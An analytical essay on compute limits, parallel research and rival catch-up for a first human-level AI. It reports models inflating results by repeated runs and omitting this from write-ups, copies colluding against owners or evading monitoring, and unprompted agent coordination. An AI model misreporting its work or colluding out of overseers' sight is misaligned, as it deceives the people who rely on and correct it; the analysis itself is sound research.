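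The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the first developer may not be able to run many copies. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a report for the research institute GovAI, he considers a future in which models stay near the level of GPT-5 when they answer quickly and gain new abilities mainly by thinking for longer. Developers would then reach human-level performance by using much more compute on every task.

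Training a model takes compute once, but longer thinking takes extra compute every time a copy does a task. Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times as much inference compute per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. The developer could instead run the original number at a hundredth of the speed, but together they would do only as much work each day as the smaller number at full speed.

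Suppose a human-level copy needs 1,000 times as many tokens per task as the example assumed. The company's chips could still generate only 5.2 million tokens a second. To finish tasks at the original pace, each copy would have to generate 10,000 tokens a second, and the copy-count formula gives 45 trillion ÷ 86.4 billion, or about 520 copies. If the company instead kept all 520,000 copies running at 10 tokens a second, a job that used to take an hour would take about six weeks.

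The first human-level system could also cost more than the people it could replace, depending on how many tokens it uses and the price of each. Denain and colleagues used a price of $10 per million tokens for GPT-5, at which a copy writing 10 tokens a second costs 36 cents an hour. A thousand times as many tokens would cost $360 an hour, compared with the $50 to $100 they give for an hour of a software engineer's time. At the 52 cents per million tokens that DeepSeek's service cost in early 2025, the same number of tokens would cost about $19.

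Ord thinks there might be a period in which human-level systems exist but cost more than equivalent human labour. During that time, the first copies would make no profits for the developer to spend on chips for more copies. Policymakers could see demonstrations, and safety researchers could study the systems, before the systems had much effect on the economy.

Ord's evidence starts with o1, the reasoning model OpenAI announced in September 2024. OpenAI published two charts of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for secondary-school students. One shows the effect of more compute for reinforcement learning, and the other shows the effect of giving the finished model more inference. By Ord's reading, 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, a developer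 would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. More inference would then improve a model with a smaller proportional increase in compute, but the model would need the extra compute for every task.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, accepts that inference often looks like the better use of compute. But it puts little weight on the 10,000 figure, because the charts behind it contain few points and OpenAI had removed the numbers from their horizontal axes. Better algorithms can also change the result greatly. In one comparison at much smaller scales, a newer reinforcement learning method raised scores more than twice as much as an older one for the same multiplication of compute.

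#### How plausible is a thousandfold increase?

Quartz (2026) reports a finding from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab that coding agents use 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary code reasoning and chat. This differs from the increase Ord has in mind, because the agents do larger tasks. Repairing a program takes much more work than answering a question about one, and it would also take a person much longer. Larger tasks don't make copies scarce in the relevant sense, since each task also replaces more human labour.

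A better measure is the number of tokens a model uses to replace an hour of human work. An hour of human thought amounts to about 30,000 tokens, and GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million on METR's hour-long tasks, or about 3 to 33 times as many. A system that needed 1,000 times as many tokens as a person would be far less efficient than GPT-5 was. But the first human-level system might also be less efficient than GPT-5 was, because it would be working at the limit of its ability, while GPT-5 was doing tasks it could already do.

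Extra inference can also improve performance only so much. Ord cites earlier work by Epoch AI, which found that ten times as much inference can help as much as three to ten times as much pre-training, but that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude, so it is probably close to the most that current methods can use productively.

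The increase needn't apply to every task either. A developer can use 1,000 times as much computing power on a hard mathematics problem and no more than before on simpler requests. If only 1 percent of the company's tasks needed the thousandfold increase, the average would rise about elevenfold. Its chips could then do the work of some 47,000 of the original copies, a large reduction but still far more than the 520 if every task needed the increase.

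Still, the best models already cost far more to run than efficient ones. By Li and Bye's figures, the chips that run one leading agent could run between 11 and 58 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their revenue estimate also implies that a leading agent brings in between $9 and $90 per hour of running, depending on how the ends of their ranges are paired. That is within the range of human wages, which makes Ord's expensive early period easy to imagine, even if the shortage turns out to be tenfold or a hundredfold.

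Ord leaves open whether developers will use most of the extra inference on customers' tasks or in training. A developer can have a model think at length about many problems, then train a new model to reach the same answers more directly. Reports suggest that OpenAI did something like this, using o1 to produce training data for its successor, o3. The developer would pay for much of the long thinking only once, and copies of the new model would be cheaper to run.

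### How long the shortage would last

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

In January 2025, for example, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did it for 0.04 cents a question, about 1/725 of the earlier price.

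Several changes produce these falls. Smaller models learn to match larger ones, often by distillation. Better software gets more tokens out of each chip, newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, and models learn to reason in fewer words. The last change is directly relevant to Ord's argument. In an example from Epoch AI, scoring about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The newer model charged more per token, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimated at the time that the cost of a given capability was falling 5- to 10-fold a year.

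The length of a shortage in years is the logarithm of its size divided by the logarithm of the annual fall in cost. A thousandfold shortage would last about 2.7 years if cost fell 13-fold a year (log 1,000 ÷ log 13). If the fall in cost turned entirely into extra copies per chip, the company would go from 520 copies to about 6,800 after one year and 88,000 after two. It would be back to 520,000 a little over eight months later.

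Other ways of measuring the fall in prices give very different answers. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. Adjusted for model quality, prices fell only about 2.1-fold a year (0.73 log points).

| Annual fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Hundredfold shortage | Thousandfold shortage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75-fold | Roodman and Bye, when a level is newly reached | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |
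| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 5-fold | Epoch AI, low end of its February 2026 range | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 2.1-fold | Zhu, adjusted for quality | 6.3 years | 9.5 years |

Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including many models that are poor value. The cheapest model matters more to a developer trying to run as many copies as possible, so Roodman and Bye's faster rates are probably the better guide. But those rates measure prices, while the number of copies depends on how much computing each one needs.

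The difference between a cheaper service and more copies matters most in the first months. Costs fall fastest just after a model reaches a new level of performance, and Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium until competitors arrive. Giving up a large profit margin makes a company's service cheaper but doesn't let it run more copies. Part of the later fall comes from newer chips, which add copies only once the developer has bought and installed them.

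Developers have been adding chips quickly, though. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and OpenAI roughly quadrupled its own in both 2024 and 2025. If the company's capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, it would need only a fourfold annual reduction in the computing per task to increase its copies 13-fold a year. (Multiplying the 3.3 by the full 13-fold fall in price would count the improvement in chips twice.)

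If the world's capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, and the company kept its share, new hardware would make up for a thousandfold shortage in about four and a half years, even if the models didn't improve.

### What could slow the fall in cost

The cost of reaching a given level of performance already falls more slowly as that level ages. Roodman and Bye found that it drops 66 percent a quarter at first but only 32 percent a quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. If the rate declined steadily between those two points and then held, a thousandfold shortage would still last about 2.7 years, because the faster early drops would offset the slower later ones. If the rate instead kept declining at the same pace, costs would level off after about three years at slightly less than 1/800 of their starting level, which would not quite end the shortage.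 Nobody has observed the newest performance levels for long enough to know which case is closer to the truth.

Epoch AI thinks that a model below some number of parameters can't be a good general agent, however its developer trains it. Many tasks also need a minimum number of steps. A model can learn to deliberate less before it writes a program, but it still has to write the program, run the tests and read the results.

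Benchmarks may also exaggerate the fall in price. Distilled models tend to do unusually well on them and to be more brittle elsewhere, so a cheap model that matches an older one's score may not be able to do the older one's job. Developers may also have trained on some of the test questions. When Zhu left out benchmarks that showed signs of this, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the annual change in the quality-adjusted price moved by 0.49 log points, two thirds the size of the main estimate. Even a careful index can therefore be far off. Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell anywhere from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, and doubted that the fastest falls would last.

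Among Zhu's results, the price per completed task is the hardest to reconcile with the reply to Ord. Over the period for which data exist, the price per token kept falling, but the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, as one would expect from Ord's argument. This pattern has lasted only a short time, and many buyers may have chosen models that use more reasoning than their tasks require, but it is a reason not to count on the 13-fold rate for work outside benchmarks.

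Competition for chips could also prolong the shortage. If demand for tokens outgrows supply, Epoch AI expects access to the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Chips could then be expensive just when each copy of the first human-level system needs many of them. The developer might use its few hundred copies only for the most valuable work, such as research into cheaper inference, and leave other work to older models.

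## What a large number of copies can do, and whether they act as one

The value of extra copies depends on the job. If the company in the example has a million separate sets of accounts to keep, twice as many copies will finish them about twice as fast. A single research project is harder to speed up, because the copies have to divide the work, wait for one another's results and fit the pieces together. Forecasts of very rapid growth depend heavily on copies doing research, since that is how the first copies would make later ones cheaper or more capable.

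### Dividing up one job

Engineers use Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, to estimate how much adding workers can speed up a job. Let F be the share of the job that workers can do at the same time, N the number of workers, and E their efficiency at working together, which is 1 if they lose no effort to coordination. The group finishes faster than one worker would by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − F + F ÷ (N × E)).

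*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives the example of a code review in which agents can split 80 percent of the work and lose 20 percent of their effort to coordination. Two agents finish 1.43 times as fast as one, four agents 2.22 times, eight agents 3.08 times and sixteen agents only 3.81 times. With 520,000 copies, the formula gives a speedup of slightly less than 5 times, because the remaining 20 percent of the work cannot be split.

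The pieces of a task also need to be of similar length. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains a main agent to hand parts of a research question to subagents, and points out that the main agent has to wait for the slowest one. Launching more subagents doesn't help if one piece is much longer than the others.

Amdahl's law assumes the size of the job is fixed, so it somewhat understates how much extra copies would help. A company with more copies would also take on bigger jobs, which have more parts to divide among the copies.

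### A ceiling on useful researchers

Many models of automated AI research assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that this is implausible. The post accompanies his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

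He starts by comparing research with manufacturing. A factory owner who doubles the workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods. A laboratory that doubles its staff could repeat the same work, but a second copy of a discovery is nearly worthless because everyone can already use the first. The extra researchers help only if they can find something different to do.

The copies also can't skip steps that have to happen in order. A training run is a long series of computations, many of which need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose productivity couldn't be doubled in ten minutes by any number of today's engineers, because they would have to find, build and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds.

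No company could run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, however many chips it had. Trammell calculates that even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Nobody could store them all, let alone test them. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and a million researchers working at once need some way to avoid duplicating experiments and to learn from each other's results.

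Trammell calls whatever makes this possible "parallelization technology". An accurate simulator of the factory would count, since it would let many engineers test changes at the same time. The software Anthropic has developed for running teams of agents would also count. In his model, effective research is the smaller of the research effort available and the effort that current parallelization technology can put to use. Better technology can raise the second amount, but developing it is itself research with the same limits.

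#### The three cases

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a simple version of the usual model, in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. Enough papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

Suppose there is one researcher at first, who writes one paper a month, and the first doubling in the number of researchers takes two papers. Each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, because the easy ideas are found first. But there are also twice as many researchers each time, so the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. If this continues, the times of all the doublings add up to 8 months, at which point progress in the model becomes infinite, though physical limits would intervene well before then. If each doubling took three times as many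 papers as the last, the doublings would take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress would slow down.

Now add Trammell's ceiling. Let it start at one useful researcher and rise by some factor each time efficiency doubles.

| Rise in the ceiling per doubling | Months for the first four doublings | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold or more | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | Explosion after 8 months, as before |
| 1.75-fold | 2, 1.7, 1.5, 1.3 | Explosion after 14 months |
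| 1.5-fold | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| None | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | Growth slows down |

The first three rows roughly match Trammell's three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

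Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to an explosion, but he objects to the evidence, especially on timing. Forethought relies on estimates of how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if that number is above 1. For computer vision, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. But those figures come from a period when, Trammell believes, a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit, so they are weak evidence of what happens when the number of researchers grows a thousandfold in a year or two.

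Forethought accepts that training time and a fixed supply of chips would slow progress, but argues that better algorithms could keep making experiments and training runs more efficient, as they have in the past. A developer could also save time by running fewer, faster copies, which would shorten the thinking between experiments but not the experiments themselves.

#### What copies have that human teams lack

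Copies can share context much more easily than human researchers can. A new human researcher needs years of education and then months to learn how a laboratory works. A new copy can start with the same weights and documents as the existing copies, and can read all their code and experiment logs. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. He also notes that AI researchers presumably won't leave to found competitors, and that their judgement about which experiments to run could improve much faster than a person's.

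Even after a large jump, the company could usefully employ only so many researchers, and nobody knows whether the jump would be closer to tenfold or a hundredfold. If it could usefully employ 5,000 human researchers, a hundredfold jump would give it research work for 500,000 copies, about as many as it can run on its training chips. After a tenfold jump it would have research work for only 50,000, and the other 450,000 would have to do something else.

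### What teams of agents have achieved so far

Trammell writes that the ceiling "has barely been studied". He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. He also suggests looking at past improvements to NanoGPT. Researchers could have found these all at once if each works on its own, but probably had to find them in sequence if each is useful only in combination with earlier ones.

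A few experiments in 2026 came close to this on a small scale. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent on three of four tasks. On one of them, a programming contest problem, the average best score rose by 21 percent. On the task closest to AI research, improving the training of a small language model, four agents did no better than one. Progress also tended to level off. In the second half of their budget, the parallel agents improved their score on the contest problem by only 1.2 percent.

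Agents can duplicate one another's work even when they can communicate. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents shared notes and past attempts while working on libexpat, a software library. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features, and the second versions added nothing to the best score. The first overlap happened before either agent could see the other's attempt. Before the second, one agent had posted a note about what it was working on, but the other would have had to reread the right note to find out.

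Management can also break down. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) gave a manager agent two, four or eight engineer agents. In its example with eight engineers, they changed more files, but the manager divided the work less carefully, and the extra activity did not produce steady progress on the whole project. Smaller teams gave mixed results. On a project called chardet, a team with four engineers raised the pass rate from a single agent's 3.5 percent to 31.7 percent, but took more than four times as long and cost nearly three times as much. On another project, cachetools, a single agent passed everything, and the team took slightly longer to do the same.

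Sometimes the computing system that agents share limits how much they get done. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once to write faster code for AI chips. Early on, about five requests were waiting for each chip, yet the chips were busy only 13 percent of the time, because each test reserved a chip while the computer was still preparing the code. After the developers fixed this and made several other changes, the system tested 3.6 times as many candidates an hour on the same chips. More agents would probably just have lengthened the queue, though the developers have not tested that directly.

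Better organisation helps. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that had specialised roles and shared their experience wrote code that took 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time to run than code from agents working independently. It also took 1.3 to 33.9 percent less time than code from agents that shared experience but had no specialised roles. The specialised teams' code was faster in all seven comparisons. This kind of organisation is parallelization technology in Trammell's sense, and it is improving. But most of these teams had fewer than ten agents, so the results are a poor guide to what half a million would do.

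### Identical copies make the same mistakes

Human research teams benefit from disagreement. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Correlated errors limit how much copies gain from averaging their answers. Suppose n copies each estimate some quantity, and the average correlation between their errors is c. By a standard statistical formula, the average of their answers is as accurate as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c) independent estimates. With a correlation of only 0.1, the company's 520,000 copies are equivalent to about 10 independent estimators, and adding more copies would never raise that number above 10.

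The formula matters most for judgements, such as which research direction is promising or whether a result is sound, and much less when there is a reliable test. If one copy in a thousand finds a faster program, the company can time the program to confirm that it is faster and ignore the other 999 copies.

Trammell thinks developers could eventually make a team of copies more diverse than a human team of the same size. Neural networks are easier to alter than brains, so a developer could fine-tune each copy differently or let it keep learning from its own work. Giving the copies different instructions takes less effort, but it doesn't change the weights, so any blind spot there would still affect every copy.

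### Epoch AI's test of automated AI research

So far this discussion has assumed that one copy can do the research and asked what happens with more copies. In October 2026, Owen and Bye published a test of that assumption in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

Owen and Bye chose a recent training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They tested two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They gave each model 3,000 chip-hours and a strong existing method, and asked it to invent a better one. The models had to do the whole project themselves, from the first ideas to the analysis, without internet access. Owen and Bye then compared the models' gains with SDPO's.

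Sol achieved a small improvement, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. On a generous reading, this was 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but Sol's method also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains made outside the rules, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and the transcripts show they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

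Reporting the best results without counting the attempts becomes more misleading as the number of copies grows. If a method does nothing and scores vary randomly around their true average, the best of 10 runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above that average, and the best of 1,000 will be about 3.2 above. A large team that reported results this way would produce many impressive but false discoveries, all of which somebody would have to check.

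Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Even when given the text of the paper, Fable 5 could not match the original result, which suggests that the models had trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

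A study from July 2026 had a similar result with more open-ended questions. According to R&D World, agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The study's researchers argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that if such weaknesses prove hard to fix, even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts of research AI does well would only slightly increase the overall pace.

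AI companies describe their own models more favourably. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major shifts in approach, and that humans make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. Both accounts could be true, since a model can be very useful for incremental work and still fail to invent a method like SDPO. Owen and Bye tested only one invention, with one agent at a time, so their results don't show how a well-organised team would do. Owen and Bye also expect rapid progress. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were getting harder to measure.

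The tests imply that copies of current systems can multiply engineering work much more readily than original research. A human-level system would by definition do better, but Trammell's ceiling would still apply.

### Goals that copies can share

Coordination would be easier if all the copies wanted the same thing. Having the same weights does not guarantee this.

Copies with the same goal can still compete if that goal is about the copy itself rather than the world. If training left a million copies wanting nobody to die of malaria, they would all want the same outcome, and none would have any reason to mind if another copy did the work. If training instead left each copy wanting to keep itself running, the copies would be just as similar, but two that needed the last free chip would want opposite outcomes.

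Many ordinary instructions also refer implicitly to the copy that follows them. Two copies with the goal "help my customer" have conflicting aims if one works for a buyer and the other for the seller.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman's paper on brain emulations, discussed earlier, is mostly about what happens when copies care more about their lineage than about themselves. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each member is ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

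Shulman expects a superorganism of emulations to be much more productive. A person's work varies a lot with tiredness, boredom and distraction. An emulation's owner could save its state when it was at its best, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when it finished. Shulman estimates that this could multiply productivity severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. Members of a superorganism would accept being deleted, which self-concerned emulations would try to escape.

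The group could also improve over time. It could teach a skill to thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep whichever learned best as the template for the next generation, and delete the others to free the hardware. It could test copies thoroughly for loyalty. It could also replace each copy after a short period with a fresh one from the same saved version, to stop their values drifting with experience.

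Shulman doesn't think a superorganism would copy itself as much as possible. If it did, wages for its skills would fall until they only just covered the cost of hardware. A group with shared, stable values could limit its numbers without patents or courts, and spend the profits on further experiments.

His most extreme example is a war in which one side could destroy the other with a first strike but would lose 90 percent of its own members in retaliation. This would be a disaster for individuals who care about their own survival, but for a superorganism that could rebuild its numbers with captured hardware, it would be no worse than routinely deleting and replacing copies.

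Some emulations might accept deletion because they believe they would survive as their copies. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. He adds that even an emulation that cares only about its own descendants has a reason to make them care about each other. If A creates B and C and cares equally about both, A does best if B and C care equally about one another.

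In a January 2010 talk in Oxford, Shulman extended the argument from emulations to intelligent programs in general, according to the abstract of *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman 2010). But the part about willingness to be deleted is weaker for today's models. Developers already start a fresh copy for each job and end it afterwards without seeking its consent. Every company gets this advantage, so it gives no lineage an edge. Such willingness would affect competition only if some models resisted deletion.

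### Hanson's rival clans

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He agreed that copies of the same worker would coordinate more easily, but he expected this to produce many clans that trade and compete. He saw no reason for one clan to absorb the rest.

Hanson's first piece of evidence is that values tend to be more integrated within a single brain than across a family or a species, and within a team or a firm than across a nation or the world. He takes this as a sign that sharing values is hard, especially on a large scale. He thinks Shulman has shown, at most, that groups with shared values should be somewhat larger than they are now.

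Hanson also doubts that values are stored separately from the rest of a mind, in a form that every copy can keep unchanged. Copies that do different work adapt to it, and their values may change along with their skills. A group could prevent this by restarting every copy from one saved version, but it would then lose much of what its members had learned. Merging an accountant and an engineer into one mind may be hard, and a copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist.

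He thinks ordinary institutions could provide most of the benefits anyway. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer cover its costs. This would require property rights, contracts and trade, but much less devotion than Shulman's superorganism requires.

A reader's comment on the post argues that whether copies act together depends on which values they share. Copies that all put the individual first gain little from sharing that value, while copies that all put the group's needs above their own lives can act together even if they disagree about other things. Hanson adds that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate very poorly. For example, the two agents that built the same features twice had no conflict of interest.

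Trained models fit Shulman's assumptions better than emulations do in one respect. Their weights are a file, and most copies don't change it as they work. A copy stores what it learns in notes, code and its own record of the job. Other copies can read these, so Hanson's problem of merging specialists is less serious. This could change if developers let each copy keep updating its weights as it learns. Trammell hopes such learning would make teams of copies more diverse and therefore better at research. It could also make their aims diverge, and a developer would then have to give up some unity to get better research.

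### When copies have different owners

The copies in the example work for thousands of customers, which is another reason to doubt that they would act as one. A bank wants its copies to serve the bank, so it chooses their tasks, can shut them down, and monitors what they do, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. A company that supplies the bank does the same with its own copies of the model. To join forces against their customers, the copies would have to want to, accept the risk of discovery, and have some way to find and trust each other across separate computer systems.

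Trust is particularly difficult for copies because many methods that would help them trust each other would also help people watch them. If one copy can recognise another by a message, an investigator may be able to send the same message. If copies can confirm each other's intentions by examining their workings, their owners might be able to as well. Anyone with access to the model can run another copy, put it in the same situation and see what it does.

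The reply is that customers control only part of what a copy does. They write its instructions, but its underlying dispositions come from the developer's training and are the same for every customer. If training left an unwanted goal in the weights, the bank's copies and the supplier's copies all have it, and neither customer can be sure that better instructions will remove it. The copies may not even need to communicate to act together. Each can predict what the others will do by working out what it would do in their position, and they may coordinate this way if they all reach the same conclusion.

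The reply works only for goals about the world. If training taught the model to serve whichever customer it is working for, shared training would make the copies loyal to different people. The bank and its supplier would then have negotiators equally loyal to their own sides. Even so, the copies could all fail in the same way at once, for instance by misreading the same news and selling the same shares. Even if no copy intended to conspire, the effect on the market could look much like that of a conspiracy.

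In August 2026 METR reported that agents from one developer had coordinated with each other without being asked to. Those agents all worked for the same company, so the finding does not settle whether copies would cooperate if their owners had conflicting interests. If they would, companies that rent the same model might be much less independent of one another than their contracts suggest; otherwise, a million copies of one model could contain thousands of independent parties.

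## How soon rivals can have an equal system

A bank that rents copies of the leading company's model can use a human-level system only as long as the company agrees. A competitor that wants to be independent needs its own weights. It can obtain the leader's weights, repeat the leader's training recipe, distil the leader's model, or reach the same ability through its own research. The lag could be days or years, depending on which of these it can do.

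### Obtaining the weights

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing compared with training it. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model is one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second.

Sometimes the owner publishes the model's weights. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI opened its Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers in October 2026 and released the weights on November 4. After such a release, the developer can no longer monitor or ban users, as Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

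Leaders rarely publish their best models, which makes it harder for rivals to match them. In September 2026 the top four models on one general index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Companies also change their minds about openness. Meta's chief executive published an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but the company later seemed to back away from them, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek released R1.

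A rival could also steal the file. In March 2023, about a week after Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, somebody posted the weights online. But Meta had shared that model with many outsiders, and the owner of a human-level system would presumably guard it much more closely.

The company can defend against theft by limiting how much data leaves the building. The chips in the example write 5.2 million tokens a second, or roughly 21 megabytes of text, so they take about 13 hours to write a terabyte. If little besides that text could leave, a thief who could hide stolen data in 1 percent of the traffic would need about eight weeks to get a terabyte out. The limit wouldn't stop an employee who walked out with a hard drive. Even a successful thief gets only one version of the model, and falls behind again when the owner trains the next.

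### Repeating the recipe

A rival that knows how the leader trained its model can do the same without repeating most of the leader's failed experiments. This could save a lot of compute, since many AI companies use more of it on experiments than on final training runs.

Catching up still takes time. Even a developer that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would have to train its own, which might take three months, according to Epoch AI. In practice, rivals have to work out how the model was made from papers, gossip and new employees, then test which parts of the method matter. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

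The main obstacle is a shortage of chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a gap that large, partly because leaders borrow ideas too, especially from developers that publish their work. Some advantages may also be hard to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead through reinforcement learning based directly on feedback from their users. A rival with few users would lack that feedback even if it knew the method.

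### Does it help to know that something is possible?

Epoch AI suggests that once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others may soon match it because they know the effort will be worthwhile. Similarly, other runners began to beat four minutes for the mile soon after Roger Bannister first did it.

OpenAI's o1 is a good test because OpenAI published its results but not its method. Several other developers had reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI announced o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a very rough guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months.

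These cases are consistent with the claim, but they don't isolate the effect of knowing. DeepSeek had published its own reinforcement learning method, GRPO, months before o1 appeared, so it was already working in the same direction. It may also have trained on OpenAI's outputs, as the US government alleges.

The atomic bomb shows the limits of such knowledge. The United States tested the first one in July 1945, about three years after the Manhattan Project began. The Soviet Union had a small programme by then, but Stalin made it a top priority only after Hiroshima. Soviet scientists copied the American plutonium design from a detailed description that spies had given them. They still needed four years, until August 1949, to test their first bomb, largely because they had to find uranium and build reactors to turn it into plutonium.

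After Hiroshima, Stalin was willing to spend more on a Soviet bomb, and spying probably saved a year or two, but the Soviets still had to produce the plutonium. Compute is the equivalent in AI. Reasoning models spread quickly because the followers already had enough chips to train one. If the first human-level system takes a training run that only two or three companies can afford, everyone else could know that it works, and even how, and still have to wait until they can get enough compute.

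### Distillation

A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University distilled o1. They selected about 5,000 of its answers, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive query once and can reuse the answer.

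The answers needed for distillation are cheap to buy. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, which would cost $40,000 at $10 per million tokens, the price of GPT-5 in the earlier estimates. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models, which would cost $1 million at the same price. The developer still has to train its own model on the answers. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, and the compute for narrow skills by much more.

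Distillation can lose much of the original model's ability, as DeepSeek's own distilled models show. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, scored 97.3 percent on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and 71.5 percent on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. A student model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8 percent on MATH but only 49.1 percent on GPQA. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8 percent on GPQA, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many tasks probably has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning as well as distilling.

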